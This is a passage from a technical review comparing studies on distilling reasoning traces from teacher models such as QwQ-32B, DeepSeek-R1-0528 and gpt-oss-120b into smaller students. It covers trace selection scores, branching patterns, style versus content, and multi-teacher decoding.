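Yang and colleagues also used the ratio to choose training data. For each problem, they picked the trace with the lowest ratio out of 33, three from each teacher. They compared the resulting students with those trained on random picks:

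| Student | Random trace | Lowest ratio | Best single teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 70.2 | 78.6 | 77.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1 | 28.5 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7 | 53.2 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.9 | 34.8 | 34.2 |

The selected traces beat random ones by 6 to 8 points, and for most students they matched or slightly beat traces from the best single teacher. Between 45% and 77% of the selected traces came from QwQ-32B, and using only QwQ-32B would have lowered scores by just 0.2 to 1.8 points. Most of the gain therefore came from finding a good teacher, with a little more from choosing between individual traces.

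In a harder test, the researchers left out QwQ-32B and the other consistently good teachers and used the ratio to choose from six candidates, with just 200 traces from each. This led them to Qwen3-30B-Thinking for all five students. It was the best choice for three of them, and the other two scored less than 2 points below what they achieved with their best teacher.

A later method approaches the problem through the speed of learning. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, object that the rank-surprisal ratio and similar scores don't directly measure whether a student can learn from a trace. They start from the quantity

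$$\rho = \frac{\lVert \nabla L \rVert^2}{L},$$

where $L$ is the student's loss on the traces and $\nabla L$ is its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If training follows the gradient in very small steps, the loss falls at a rate of $\rho L$, so a larger $\rho$ means a faster proportional drop. Calculating a gradient for every trace would be expensive, so LARK estimates $\rho$ from the student's token probabilities. It also includes a penalty to stop the selection from concentrating on a single trace. Yu and colleagues report that LARK does better than earlier selection methods across several base models.

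### What holds across the comparisons

No comparison supports choosing a teacher by its test scores alone. The strongest model was the best teacher in the Klear-Reasoner experiment, but in the grid of 11 teachers, weaker models taught better in many cases. Phi-4-reasoning-plus was the worst teacher in both studies that included it, whichever student model it taught.

Removing wrong answers doesn't seem to matter much either, at least for students of this size. Guha and colleagues gained nothing from it overall, and Su and colleagues gained only on easy questions. When Yang and colleagues removed wrong answers before selecting traces by the ratio, the average score fell from 51.3 to 50.7.

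The order of R1 and QwQ-32B does depend on the experiment. The table gives QwQ-32B's lead in points, so a negative number means that R1 was ahead:

| Comparison | R1 version | Student | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guha and colleagues | R1 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +6.8 | +2.3 |
| Su and colleagues | R1 | Qwen3-8B-Base | −0.9 | −6.5 |
| Su and colleagues | R1-0528 | Qwen3-8B-Base | −11.1 | −8.6 |
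| Yang and colleagues | R1-0528 | Five base models | −1.0 to +5.4 | – |

The last two rows are the hardest to reconcile, because both use R1-0528. The choice of student is unlikely to explain R1-0528's 11-point lead with Qwen3-8B. That model is between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B in size and belongs to the same family. In the grid, QwQ-32B led R1-0528 by 5.4 points when the student was Qwen3-4B, and the two teachers tied when it was Qwen3-14B.

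The amount of data is a more likely explanation. The students in the grid trained on only 5,000 traces, and one of Yang and colleagues' experiments shows that more data can help one student and hurt another. They compared a combined set of 55,000 traces, one set from each of the 11 teachers, with the 5,000 traces selected by the ratio. With the larger set, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 28.5 to 41.5, while Qwen3-14B fell from 78.6 to 72.7. A ranking of teachers based on 5,000 traces may therefore not apply to a corpus of a million.

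## Why do DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss traces produce different students?

gpt-oss-120b was one of the worst teachers in the grid of 11 that Yang and colleagues tested, but Du and colleagues found that it taught better than R1-0528. A larger matched comparison, published in April 2026, agrees with Du and colleagues and offers an explanation: R1-0528 jumps between ideas more often, and its students pick up the habit. Experiments with filtered traces partly support this, but more than half of the gap between the two teachers' students remained after filtering.

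### Half a million problems, two teachers

Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, gave about 500,000 maths problems to both R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b. They kept only traces that reached the right answer in under 32,000 tokens, then trained four base models on each teacher's traces, with the same settings and nearly the same number of parameter updates. The scores below are averages over MATH-500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and two other sets of competition problems, BeyondAIME and HMMT 2025.

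| Base model | R1-0528's student | gpt-oss-120b's student | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 54.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5 | 76.3 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4 | 62.7 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5 | 50.5 | 21.0 |

For the Qwen models, the gap comes from the harder tests. Both teachers' students scored at least 95% on MATH-500, but the gpt-oss students led by 7 to 8 points on BeyondAIME. The Llama students differed on every test. On AIME 2024, for example, the gpt-oss student scored 53.8 and the R1-0528 student scored 20.1.

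Li and colleagues tested whether R1-0528's students needed more training. They varied training length from 1,500 to 4,500 updates for two of the base models, but the gap remained.

R1-0528's students also write longer answers, so the token limit in the tests may have cut some of them off. Raising the limit from 32,000 to 96,000 tokens improved the score of R1-0528's Qwen2.5-7B student from 49.5 to 54.9, slightly above what gpt-oss's student had scored with the lower limit. But Li and colleagues report that gpt-oss's students were still ahead when both had the higher limit, so the lower limit explains only part of the gap.

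### Why the lower loss was misleading

R1-0528's students had a lower training loss than gpt-oss's students, at about 0.2–0.3 per token versus 0.6, but did worse on the tests. Tian and colleagues, by contrast, had treated a low loss as a sign of good training data.

The two losses are hard to compare because they were measured on different texts. Li and colleagues found that most tokens in a trace, such as the digits in a routine calculation, are easy to predict. After training, Qwen3-8B had a loss below 0.1 on about 75% of the tokens in R1-0528's traces. The difficult tokens were often words that begin a new step, such as "Perhaps", "Another" and "probably" in R1-0528's traces and "Thus", "yields" and "Check" in gpt-oss's.

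The students learned these words about equally well from both teachers. On a selection of them, the average loss fell from 3.54 to 1.53 for R1-0528 and from 4.08 to 1.78 for gpt-oss, a drop of about 56% in each case. The two teachers' traces differed in how many easy tokens surrounded these words.

Suppose that 15 of every 100 tokens are difficult in one teacher's traces and 32 in the other's. If the difficult tokens have losses of 1.5 and 1.8, and every easy token has a loss of 0.02, the averages are

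$$\frac{15 \times 1.5 + 85 \times 0.02}{100} = 0.24 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{32 \times 1.8 + 68 \times 0.02}{100} = 0.59.$$

These invented shares roughly reproduce the real losses. Most of the difference comes from the number of difficult tokens, since the second average would still be 0.49 if its difficult tokens had a loss of 1.5.

Li and colleagues conclude that R1-0528's traces contain fewer useful signals per token, but a high share of difficult tokens isn't necessarily a sign of denser reasoning. gpt-oss often leaves out articles and subjects, which are easy to predict, and this alone would raise the average loss on its traces. The calculation explains why the losses differ, but not why gpt-oss's students solve more problems.

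### Four types of reasoning step

To look for that explanation, Li and colleagues compared what the teachers do from one step to the next. They split each trace at line breaks, question marks and full stops, so a step is usually a sentence, and sorted the steps into four types:

- Propose: the model suggests a new idea, a hypothesis or another approach.
- Deduce: it calculates something or draws a conclusion from what it has just established.
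- Verify: it pauses to check a result or ask whether the approach makes sense.
- Backtrack: it recognises an error or dead end and abandons the current approach.

They applied this to both teachers' traces on the same 100 problems. R1-0528 used 25,978 steps and gpt-oss used 11,316.

| | R1-0528 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | 33.3% | 22.5% |
| Deduce | 62.0% | 74.6% |
| Verify and Backtrack together | 4.7% | 2.9% |
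| Probability that another Propose follows a Propose | 0.53 | 0.34 |

These percentages don't show how much longer the R1-0528 traces are. R1-0528 wrote nearly twice as many Deduce steps per trace as gpt-oss (161 and 84) and about three and a half times as many Propose steps (about 87 and 25).

The last row of the table comes from a transition matrix, which gives the probability that one type of step follows another. Here is an invented trace for the problem "Two consecutive whole numbers have a product of 156. What is their sum?"

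| Step | Type |
|---|---|
| Perhaps I can factorise 156. | Propose |
| Or I could start from its square root. | Propose |
| The root is about 12.5, so the numbers are 11 and 12. | Deduce |
| Check: 11 × 12 = 132. | Verify |
| That's wrong, so I'll drop this pair. | Backtrack |
| Maybe the numbers are on either side of 12.5. | Propose |
| That gives 12 and 13. | Deduce |
| Their sum is 25. | Deduce |

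Three steps in this trace are proposals. One is followed by another proposal and two by deductions, so the Propose row of the matrix contains 1/3 and 2/3. The other rows work in the same way, except that the final step doesn't count because nothing follows it:

| From / to | Propose | Deduce | Verify | Backtrack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Deduce | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
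| Verify | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Backtrack | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the probability of staying in Propose is $p$, a run of proposals lasts $1/(1-p)$ steps on average, or about 2.1 steps for R1-0528 and 1.5 for gpt-oss. Li and colleagues interpret R1-0528's longer runs as a habit of raising ideas without following them up.

However, a model that makes more proposals will also put more of them side by side. If the order of steps were random, a proposal would follow another 33.3% of the time for R1-0528 and 22.5% for gpt-oss. The actual rates are 1.6 and 1.5 times as high. The two teachers therefore cluster their proposals to a similar degree and differ mainly in how many they make.

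#### How reliable are the labels?

The labels come from DeepSeek-V3.2, made by the same company as R1-0528. It may label steps written in R1-0528's style differently from those in gpt-oss's, though it's hard to say which teacher this would favour. Human experts agreed with 92.5% of its labels on 200 steps, but Li and colleagues don't give separate figures for the two teachers. If the errors were mostly in one teacher's traces, they could account for much of the 10.8-point difference in Propose steps.

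A bigger problem is that the labels partly depend on wording. The instructions to DeepSeek-V3.2 listed "Perhaps" and "Alternatively" as signs of a proposal, and "Thus" and "So" as signs of a deduction. These same words distinguish the two teachers' styles.

One of R1-0528's students was looking for the point where a rotated parabola meets the original one. In its trace, DeepSeek-V3.2 labelled "Let's think geometrically" as Deduce, although it introduces a new approach. It applied the label Propose to a sentence that considers a point and immediately rejects it, probably because the sentence begins with "Perhaps". Some of the measured branching may therefore be cautious wording. The human check can't rule this out if the experts followed the same definitions.

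### The students inherit the pattern

Li and colleagues also labelled the answers that the two Qwen3-8B students gave to the AIME 2024 problems. The student trained on R1-0528's traces had a 12% higher probability of following one proposal with another. The Llama students showed a similar difference. Both students in each pair started from the same base model, so the difference must come from their training.

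The researchers argue that R1-0528's students get stuck making repeated proposals and fail to reach an answer. In the parabola example, the student makes four proposals in a row before it tries a different approach. But the difficulty of reaching an answer could also cause the repeated proposals, since a student that can't solve a problem may keep making new ones. To find out whether this branching lowers accuracy, the researchers had to change the training data.

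### Does branching cause the gap?

In their first experiment, the researchers randomly deleted 10% of the steps in every trace and trained new students on the rest. The students trained on gpt-oss traces got clearly worse, while those trained on R1-0528 traces barely changed and sometimes improved. For Qwen3-8B, the contrast was similar when they deleted 20% or 30%.

This result is good evidence that R1-0528's traces contain more steps that a student doesn't need. It provides little evidence about branching, because random deletion removes both proposals and deductions and leaves their proportions about the same. A trace that repeated every calculation twice would also remain useful to a student after random deletion, even if it never changed approach.

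The second experiment addressed the question more directly. Labelling every step in 500,000 traces would have cost too much, so the researchers used two proxies to find the traces with the most branching.

One substitute compares the number of steps that the two teachers took on the same problem:

$$\frac{n_{\text{R1}} - n_{\text{gpt-oss}}}{n_{\text{R1}}}.$$

If R1-0528 took 260 steps and gpt-oss took 113, the value is (260 − 113) / 260, or 0.57. Removing the 10% of R1-0528's traces with the highest values raised the average score by 1.5 points for Qwen3-8B and 1.6 for Qwen2.5-7B. Removing 20% raised it by only 1.0 and 0.2 points, respectively. The value measures branching only indirectly, because the extra steps can be of any type.

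The other substitute is the share of steps that contain words such as "Perhaps", "Another" or "Alternatively". Li and colleagues trained students on the traces with the lowest shares and, as a control, on an equal number with the highest shares:

| Traces kept | Qwen3-8B: lowest / highest | Qwen2.5-7B: lowest / highest | Qwen2.5-7B, 96,000-token limit: lowest / highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 58.2 / 56.8 | 51.3 / 49.3 | 58.5 / 54.5 |
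| 80% | 59.4 / 56.4 | 51.2 / 49.0 | 58.0 / 54.5 |
| 50% | 59.6 / 56.2 | 50.7 / 48.3 | 55.8 / 50.5 |
| All traces | 57.4 | 49.5 | 54.9 |

The traces with fewer branching words produced the better student in all nine comparisons. Some of the differences are small, and the paper doesn't mention repeating the training, but chance is unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern.

Length doesn't explain the gains either. When Li and colleagues removed the longest 20% of traces instead, scores fell by 2.9 points for Qwen3-8B and 5.1 for Qwen2.5-7B. With the higher output limit, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell by 6.5 points. The longest traces probably come from the hardest problems, which students need to train on.

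These results show that R1-0528's traces are better training data after the ones with many branching words are removed, but they don't establish that branching itself harms the students. Filtering by trace also changes which problems remain, so the two groups may differ in subject or in how the teacher solved the problems. For example, a trace that often says "perhaps" might reach the right answer by guessing, and students might do worse because they learn to guess. A stronger test would compare two R1-0528 traces of similar length on the same problem, one with many changes of approach and one with few.

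Even if branching is the cause, filtering recovers only part of the gap. With the 32,000-token limit, the best filtered students recovered 2.2 of the 5.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 1.8 of the 5.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B. The filtered traces may still branch more than gpt-oss's, so the full effect of branching could be larger. The researchers report no filtering results for Llama-3.1-8B, where the gap was four times as wide.

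### Similar accuracy with fewer tokens

Shmidman and colleagues, at NVIDIA and the Israeli research centre DICTA, compared the same two teachers and found little difference in accuracy. The students were two 12-billion-parameter models. The table gives each score with the average answer length in tokens.

| Base model and test | gpt-oss-120b's student | R1-0528's student |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo, AIME 2025 | 30.0 (12,951) | 23.3 (29,328) |
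| Mistral-Nemo, MATH-500 | 88.8 (3,456) | 88.0 (14,293) |
| Mistral-Nemo, GSM8K | 96.4 (609) | 97.2 (3,883) |
| Nemotron-Nano, AIME 2025 | 83.3 (7,980) | 83.3 (20,179) |
| Nemotron-Nano, MATH-500 | 98.0 (1,350) | 99.0 (5,931) |
| Nemotron-Nano, GSM8K | 97.0 (375) | 97.7 (2,010) |

Students trained on R1-0528 traces used about four times as many tokens overall as those trained on gpt-oss traces, and more than twice as many on AIME. Their shorter answers make the gpt-oss students cheaper to run.

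The similar accuracy contradicts Li and colleagues less than it seems to. The table's scores are labelled pass@8, which normally gives a student the same credit for solving a problem once in eight attempts as for solving it every time. Li and colleagues averaged over attempts, which would reveal a difference in reliability that pass@8 can hide. GSM8K and MATH-500 were also too easy to separate most of these students, and the only clear gap, on AIME 2025 with Mistral-Nemo, is 9 problems against 7.

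The output limit may also have affected that result. The Mistral-Nemo student trained on R1-0528 traces averaged 29,328 tokens on AIME with a limit of 32,768, so many of its attempts probably hit the limit before reaching an answer.

### Why did gpt-oss teach worse in other experiments?

The four matched comparisons on maths give conflicting results about which teacher is better. The table gives gpt-oss-120b's lead over R1-0528 in points, so a negative number means R1-0528 was ahead. The ranges cover different students in the comparisons by Li and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, and individual test scores in the other two.

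| Comparison | Problems | gpt-oss-120b's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | About 500,000 | +4.8 to +21.0 |
| Shmidman and colleagues | 242,000 | −1.0 to +6.7 |
| Du and colleagues | 50,000 | +10.0 to +17.7 |
| Yang and colleagues | 5,000 | −12.9 to −6.6 |

The choice of student can't explain why Li et al. and Yang et al. got conflicting results, since both used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Llama had the largest gap in both studies, but in opposite directions. Wrong answers are also an unlikely cause, since 80% of gpt-oss's traces in the grid and 85% of R1-0528's were correct.

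The amount of training text may be a better explanation. In the grid, gpt-oss's Llama student was trained on only about 130 million tokens, including repeats, while R1-0528's was trained on about 600 million. Shmidman and colleagues trained each student on about 11.5 billion.

gpt-oss's traces were also less familiar to the students. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B had an average loss of 1.42 per token on them, compared with 0.95 on R1-0528's. A student may need a lot of text to learn such an unfamiliar style, and only then benefit from the reasoning. The Llama student in the grid seems not to have got that far. It averaged 15.2 over four tests, so it can't have scored above 61 on MATH-500, where the one trained by Li and colleagues scored 94.8. Training students of both teachers on 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 problems would test this explanation directly.

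The length of gpt-oss's traces may matter as well. Du and colleagues used its high reasoning mode to make its traces similar in length to R1-0528's. Students trained on the gpt-oss traces scored 77.1 on AIME 2025, against 59.4 for those trained on R1-0528's. A half-and-half mixture scored 66.3, so combining the teachers brought no benefit over using gpt-oss alone. However, some reference answers in the dataset came from gpt-oss's own majority vote, which may have favoured it.

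Yang and colleagues also list gpt-oss in its high mode, but its traces were shorter than the roughly 3,500 tokens that Shmidman and colleagues got with the default setting. The two studies used different problems, but R1-0528's traces were also shorter in Yang and colleagues' grid, by a similar proportion. The high mode therefore seems to have added little length, and it may not have worked as intended in the grid.

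#### Students that already have a style

gpt-oss has done badly as a teacher of code too. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, trained Qwen3-8B on its traces for programming problems. Unlike the students in the grid, this version of Qwen3-8B was already a reasoning model. Its score fell from 55.1 to 41.3 on one version of LiveCodeBench and from 18.8 to 8.7 on OJBench, another programming test. The same traces improved the base version of the model, though it still finished below the original Qwen3-8B.

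R1-0528's traces also lowered Qwen3-8B's scores, but apparently by less. Huang and colleagues developed a method in which the student writes the connecting phrases of a trace and the teacher writes the rest. The method beat training on ordinary gpt-oss traces by 16.8 points and training on ordinary R1-0528 traces by only 3.5.

One proposed explanation is a mismatch between the teacher's style and the student's. *TraceForge* (2026) offers some support, reporting gains of 3.7 and 7.1 points on two coding tests from replacing a teacher's traces with ones in the style of the student's model family. But style can't be the only cause, because Qwen3-8B also got worse, falling to 14.2 on OJBench, when it trained on traces it had written itself with the teacher's answers as a guide.

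In *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025), Motif Technologies reports a similar failure. Adding data from gpt-oss-120b cut its model's LiveCodeBench score from 51.8 to 33.9, while data from another open model, seed-oss-36b, raised it to 63.7. The company also suspects that a mismatch in reasoning style caused the drop. The model's training sources included Mixture-of-Thoughts, which R1 wrote, so the model may already have learned to reason like R1. But the experiment didn't include a matching set of new R1 traces, so it can't show whether R1 or gpt-oss is the better teacher.

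A student that has already learned one reasoning style doesn't always lose accuracy when trained on another. Nemotron-Nano had also trained on R1 traces before Shmidman and colleagues used it, yet it learned gpt-oss's shorter style and solved just as many AIME problems. That experiment was on maths and used far more text, and either difference could explain why accuracy didn't fall.

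## Does a student learn from the style of a trace or from its content?

Some experiments separate a trace's style from its content by keeping part of the text fixed and changing which model writes the rest. They suggest that a student doesn't need the words its teacher habitually uses. It is harder to say how much else the student doesn't need, partly because a word like "wait" is a habit of wording that also marks a decision to reconsider.

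### The same answers with different reasoning

Developers who want to learn from the strongest closed models can usually get the answers but not the full reasoning. In *TraceForge*, the independent researcher Yan Wang had another model write the missing part, in the style of the student's own family. The student was Qwen3.5-9B-Base, and the method had four steps:

1. A Qwen model, the generator, trained on 10,000 conversations with Qwen3.8-Max. It saw each conversation and its final answer, and learned to write the reasoning that came between them.
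2. A second model, the critic, learned to tell real Qwen reasoning from the generator's.
3. The two models trained against each other for five rounds.
4. The generator received a different teacher's answers and wrote several candidate traces for each, and the critic picked the most convincing one.

Wang then trained the student on five sets of 5,000 examples with the same prompts, all from coding sessions. The table gives the final scores on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two tests of short Python programs, with the best score during training in brackets. Fable 5 is an Anthropic model, GPT-6.1-SOL is an OpenAI model, and TraceInversion is an earlier method for reconstructing hidden reasoning.

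| Who wrote the reasoning | Who wrote the answers | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | 64.6 (66.5) | 52.4 (57.4) |
| Wang's generator | Fable 5 | 68.3 (68.3) | 59.5 (59.5) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | 47.0 (48.8) | 24.6 (52.1) |
| TraceInversion | GPT-6.1-SOL | 3.7 (22.0) | 6.6 (42.6) |
| Wang's generator | GPT-6.1-SOL | 59.2 (59.2) | 60.1 (60.1) |

When paired with Fable 5's answers, generated reasoning produced a better student than Fable 5's own reasoning did, by 3.7 points on HumanEval+ and 7.1 on MBPP+. The HumanEval+ gap is six problems out of 164, and it depends heavily on when training stops. The student trained on Fable 5's own traces was 10 points ahead after 600 updates, with a score of 66.5, but it scored 33.5 after 1,200 updates and 64.6 at the end. The MBPP+ result is more convincing because the student trained on generated reasoning led at all five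 checkpoints, though Wang trained each student only once.

Wang suspects that the student found its own family's style easier to learn. But Qwen3.8-Max's real traces have that style too, and they produced a much worse student. Worse answers in those traces might explain the difference, but Wang reports about the same results when Qwen3.8-Max's answers replace Fable 5's after the generated reasoning. This suggests that something in the generated reasoning other than its style helped the student.

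One possible explanation is hindsight. The generator saw a strong teacher's answer before writing its traces, so they could lead straight to a good solution, whereas Qwen3.8-Max had to search for one. The experiment therefore changed the content of the reasoning as well as its style, and Wang accepts that it doesn't isolate style. The experiment does show that a student can learn from a strong teacher without seeing that teacher's reasoning.

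### Weak reasoning or broken output?

The jump from 3.7 and 6.6 to about 60 with GPT-6.1-SOL's answers looks like overwhelming evidence for the generated traces. The scores during training tell a different story (HumanEval+ first, then MBPP+):

| Updates | TraceInversion's reasoning | Wang's generator |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 7.9 / 35.2 | 0.6 / 10.3 |
| 600 | 11.0 / 24.6 | 13.4 / 30.4 |
| 900 | 22.0 / 42.6 | 42.1 / 49.5 |
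| 1,200 | 17.7 / 28.6 | 48.2 / 57.9 |
| 1,600 | 3.7 / 6.6 | 59.2 / 60.1 |

The TraceInversion student solved 43% of the MBPP+ problems after 900 updates, so its final score of 6.6% is a poor measure of how well it could reason. Wang found that its outputs increasingly fell into loops and meaningless repetition. Its scores on multiple-choice tests, which it answered without writing out reasoning, stayed level with the other students'. Most of the drop on MBPP+ was therefore probably a failure to produce a usable answer.

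The exact failure is unclear because *TraceForge* reports neither the share of outputs without runnable code nor the base model's score before training. A very low score can also be temporary, as the student that finished near 60 scored 0.6 on HumanEval+ after 300 updates. At 900 updates, when both students were producing working programs, the student trained on generated traces led by 20 points on one test and 7 on the other. These gaps are large, but much smaller than the final ones.

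### Letting the teacher and student share the writing

Huang and colleagues, whose Qwen3-8B student got worse at programming after training on gpt-oss-120b's traces, tried to keep the teacher's solutions and remove its style. In their method, TESSY, the two models take turns to write a single trace:

1. The student starts, writing up to 20 tokens.
2. A small classifier finds the first token that belongs to the solution and deletes everything from there on. This leaves only phrases such as "Okay, let's see".
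3. The teacher continues from that point, also up to 20 tokens at a time. A second classifier deletes everything from the first connecting phrase on.
4. The turns alternate until the reasoning ends. The student then writes the final answer alone.

In a problem about two consecutive whole numbers with a product of 156, the student might write "Okay, let's see. The numbers are 10 and", and the classifier would keep only "Okay, let's see." The teacher might continue with "The root is about 12.5, so 12 × 13 = 156. Thus the sum", and lose everything from "Thus" onward. The student then writes the next connecting phrase. If it writes "So", the teacher will probably finish the problem, but if it writes "But wait", the teacher will probably check the result. TESSY therefore gives the student some control over the direction of the reasoning as well as its tone.

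The student generated about 22% of the tokens in the resulting traces. Training on 80,000 of these traces raised Qwen3-8B's score from 25.4 to 36.7 on LiveCodeBench-Pro, a harder version of LiveCodeBench, and from 18.8 to 25.4 on OJBench.

The gain depended on who wrote the final answer. The next table gives the LiveCodeBench-Pro and OJBench scores for each combination:

| Reasoning | gpt-oss writes the final answer | Qwen3-8B writes the final answer |
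|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss alone | 22.1 / 8.7 | 24.4 / 12.5 |
| Both models in turns | 24.4 / 11.9 | 36.7 / 25.4 |

Either change alone added 2 to 4 points, while the two together added about 15 and 17. So replacing the connecting phrases in the reasoning does not by itself explain TESSY's success.

gpt-oss's final answers seem to do damage of their own. When Qwen3-8B wrote all the reasoning and gpt-oss only the answers, the student's score on one version of LiveCodeBench fell from 55.1 to 35.3, below the 41.3 it got when gpt-oss wrote everything. gpt-oss likes to add lemmas, proofs and a complexity analysis to its code, and Qwen3-8B doesn't. Some of the harm may therefore come from the layout of the answer and have little to do with reasoning.

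The benefit also varied with the teacher. The table compares TESSY's lead over ordinary traces on OJBench with how similar each teacher's word use was to Qwen3-8B's, where 1 means identical:

| Teacher | TESSY's lead | Similarity of ordinary traces | Similarity of TESSY traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 16.8 | 0.849 | 0.898 |
| R1-0528 | 3.5 | 0.846 | 0.960 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 1.1 | 0.899 | 0.971 |

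Something besides unfamiliar wording must contribute to the harm from gpt-oss's traces. R1-0528's traces were just as far from the student's vocabulary, but TESSY made much less difference for them.

Another student, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, had no trouble with gpt-oss's style. It improved on all four programming tests after training on ordinary gpt-oss traces, for example from 17.6 to 24.2 on LiveCodeBench-Pro. With TESSY, that score was only slightly higher, at 26.2, though the gap was larger on an easier test. Huang and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-8B had more to lose because it had been trained more thoroughly.

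TESSY also made the traces about 7,600 tokens shorter on average than those from gpt-oss alone. With a limit of 40,000 tokens, the shared traces solved 11 percentage points more of the OJBench problems than gpt-oss did alone. gpt-oss overtook them only when its limit was 64,000 tokens. Some of the student's gain may therefore come from traces that reach a solution sooner.

### Traces as networks of moves

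Another approach looks at the order of a trace's moves and ignores the wording. *The Molecular Structure of Thought* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one that developed LOT) treats a trace as a network of steps joined by four types of link: deep reasoning, which extends the argument; self-reflection, which returns to an earlier step; self-exploration, which opens a new possibility; and routine calculation. The paper summarises the order of these moves in a transition matrix, as Li and colleagues did for R1-0528 and gpt-oss.

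The paper compares deep reasoning to the covalent bonds that hold a molecule together, self-reflection to the hydrogen bonds that fold a protein, and self-exploration to weak van der Waals forces. This is only an analogy. Attention scores determine how strongly a model draws on each earlier token, and the paper calls them energies because the formula that converts them into weights resembles one from physics. But standard attention uses that formula for any text, so the resemblance isn't evidence that reasoning behaves like a molecule.

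#### Do the keywords matter?

Chen and colleagues tested whether students learn reasoning moves or just the words that mark them. They edited QwQ-32B's traces with substitutions such as "hold on" for "wait" and "perhaps" for "maybe". Students trained on the edited traces eventually did about as well as those trained on the originals, but learned more slowly.

According to the main text, one of the two edited datasets had no keywords, but the appendix lists synonyms used in both. If the appendix is right, the test shows that a student doesn't need a particular word, but not that it would learn equally well without any sign of a change of direction, because "hold on" is as clear a sign as "wait".

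#### Can a student learn from the structure alone?

A further experiment tried to transfer a teacher's structure without its text. The researchers measured the transition matrix of gpt-oss-120b or QwQ-32B and drew a random sequence of moves from it. They then prompted an ordinary instruction-following model to write each step as the type that came up. The scores are averages over six maths tests, after training on 20,000 examples:

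| Student | Ordinary model's traces | With gpt-oss's structure | With QwQ's structure | gpt-oss's real traces | QwQ's real traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.6 | 22.9 | 22.4 | 33.7 | 21.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 27.8 | 32.4 | 32.3 | 39.3 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.5 | 44.9 | 44.3 | 48.9 | 46.3 |

Adding a reasoning model's structure to the traces helped all three students, but repeated prompting may also have made the traces longer and more careful, regardless of the order of the moves. A control with the same number of moves in shuffled order would distinguish between these explanations.

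Using gpt-oss's structure instead of QwQ-32B's made little difference. The results were within 0.6 points of each other, while the two models' real traces produced gaps of 3 to 13 points. The transition matrix didn't capture what made gpt-oss the better teacher here.

Structure also did little for hard problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 12.5 on AIME 2024 before training, 8.1 after training on text with gpt-oss's structure, and 25.4 after training on gpt-oss's real traces. The paper reports the same scores on five of six tests for two R1 students of very different sizes, which is probably a copying error, so its numbers need some caution. The AIME gap is still large enough to take seriously.

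### Mixing traces from several teachers

Chen and colleagues trained students on a mixture of traces from R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b, two teachers that each produce good students on their own. They used 10,000 traces from each, either shuffled together or one teacher after the other. These students did clearly worse than those trained on 20,000 traces from either teacher alone, and their pattern of moves varied from sample to sample.

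The result surprised the researchers because the two teachers' transition matrices had a correlation of at least 0.9. But a correlation this high can hide a big difference. Here are two invented teachers:

| Previous move | Teacher A: reason / reflect / explore | Teacher B: reason / reflect / explore |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | 0.7 / 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.8 / 0.1 / 0.1 |
| Reflect | 0.6 / 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.7 / 0.2 / 0.1 |
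| Explore | 0.5 / 0.1 / 0.4 | 0.7 / 0.1 / 0.2 |

The correlation between the two sets of nine numbers is 0.94, yet A is always twice as likely as B to explore next. So R1-0528 and gpt-oss could reason quite differently, as Li and colleagues found.

Mixing these two teachers isn't always harmful. In Du and colleagues' larger experiment, a half-and-half mixture gave a score between those of the two teachers. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, each teacher also supplied only half as many traces to the mixture, so the students had less practice with each style.

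#### Combining teachers within a trace

In *Distilling Long-CoT Reasoning through Collaborative Stepwise Multi-Teacher Decoding*, Yun, Shin and colleagues (2026) got better results by combining teachers within each trace. QwQ-32B, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus each proposed a next step. A scoring model then calculated the probability of the correct answer after each proposal, and the method kept the four most promising partial traces. The teachers continued from those, so each built on text the others had written.

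The researchers compared this with choosing the best complete trace, using the same scoring model. They trained R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which had scored 71.6 on AIME 2024 and 53.8 on AIME 2025, on traces for 817 problems:

| Method | QwQ-32B only | Three teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best complete trace | 74.2 / 62.7 | 75.0 / 62.1 |
| Build the trace step by step | 75.8 / 64.4 | 79.6 / 70.2 |

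Using more teachers brought almost no benefit when each trace came from a single model, but it added 4 to 6 points when several teachers contributed to each trace. With R1-Distill-Llama-8B as the student, training on complete traces from three teachers lowered the AIME 2024 score from 46.5 to 41.3, while training on QwQ-32B's traces alone raised it to 48.5. When traces were built step by step, the student scored 54.0 with three teachers and 50.4 with one.

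Extra compute doesn't explain the advantage, because doubling the number of complete traces to choose from left the 32B student at 74.6 and 63.8. A shared format may explain some of it. All the teachers wrote under numbered step headings, and splitting the text at line breaks instead lowered the scores to 76.7 and 67.7. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the worst teacher in both earlier comparisons that included it, supplied more of the late steps, while the other two teachers supplied most of the early ones.

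#### Weighting the teachers

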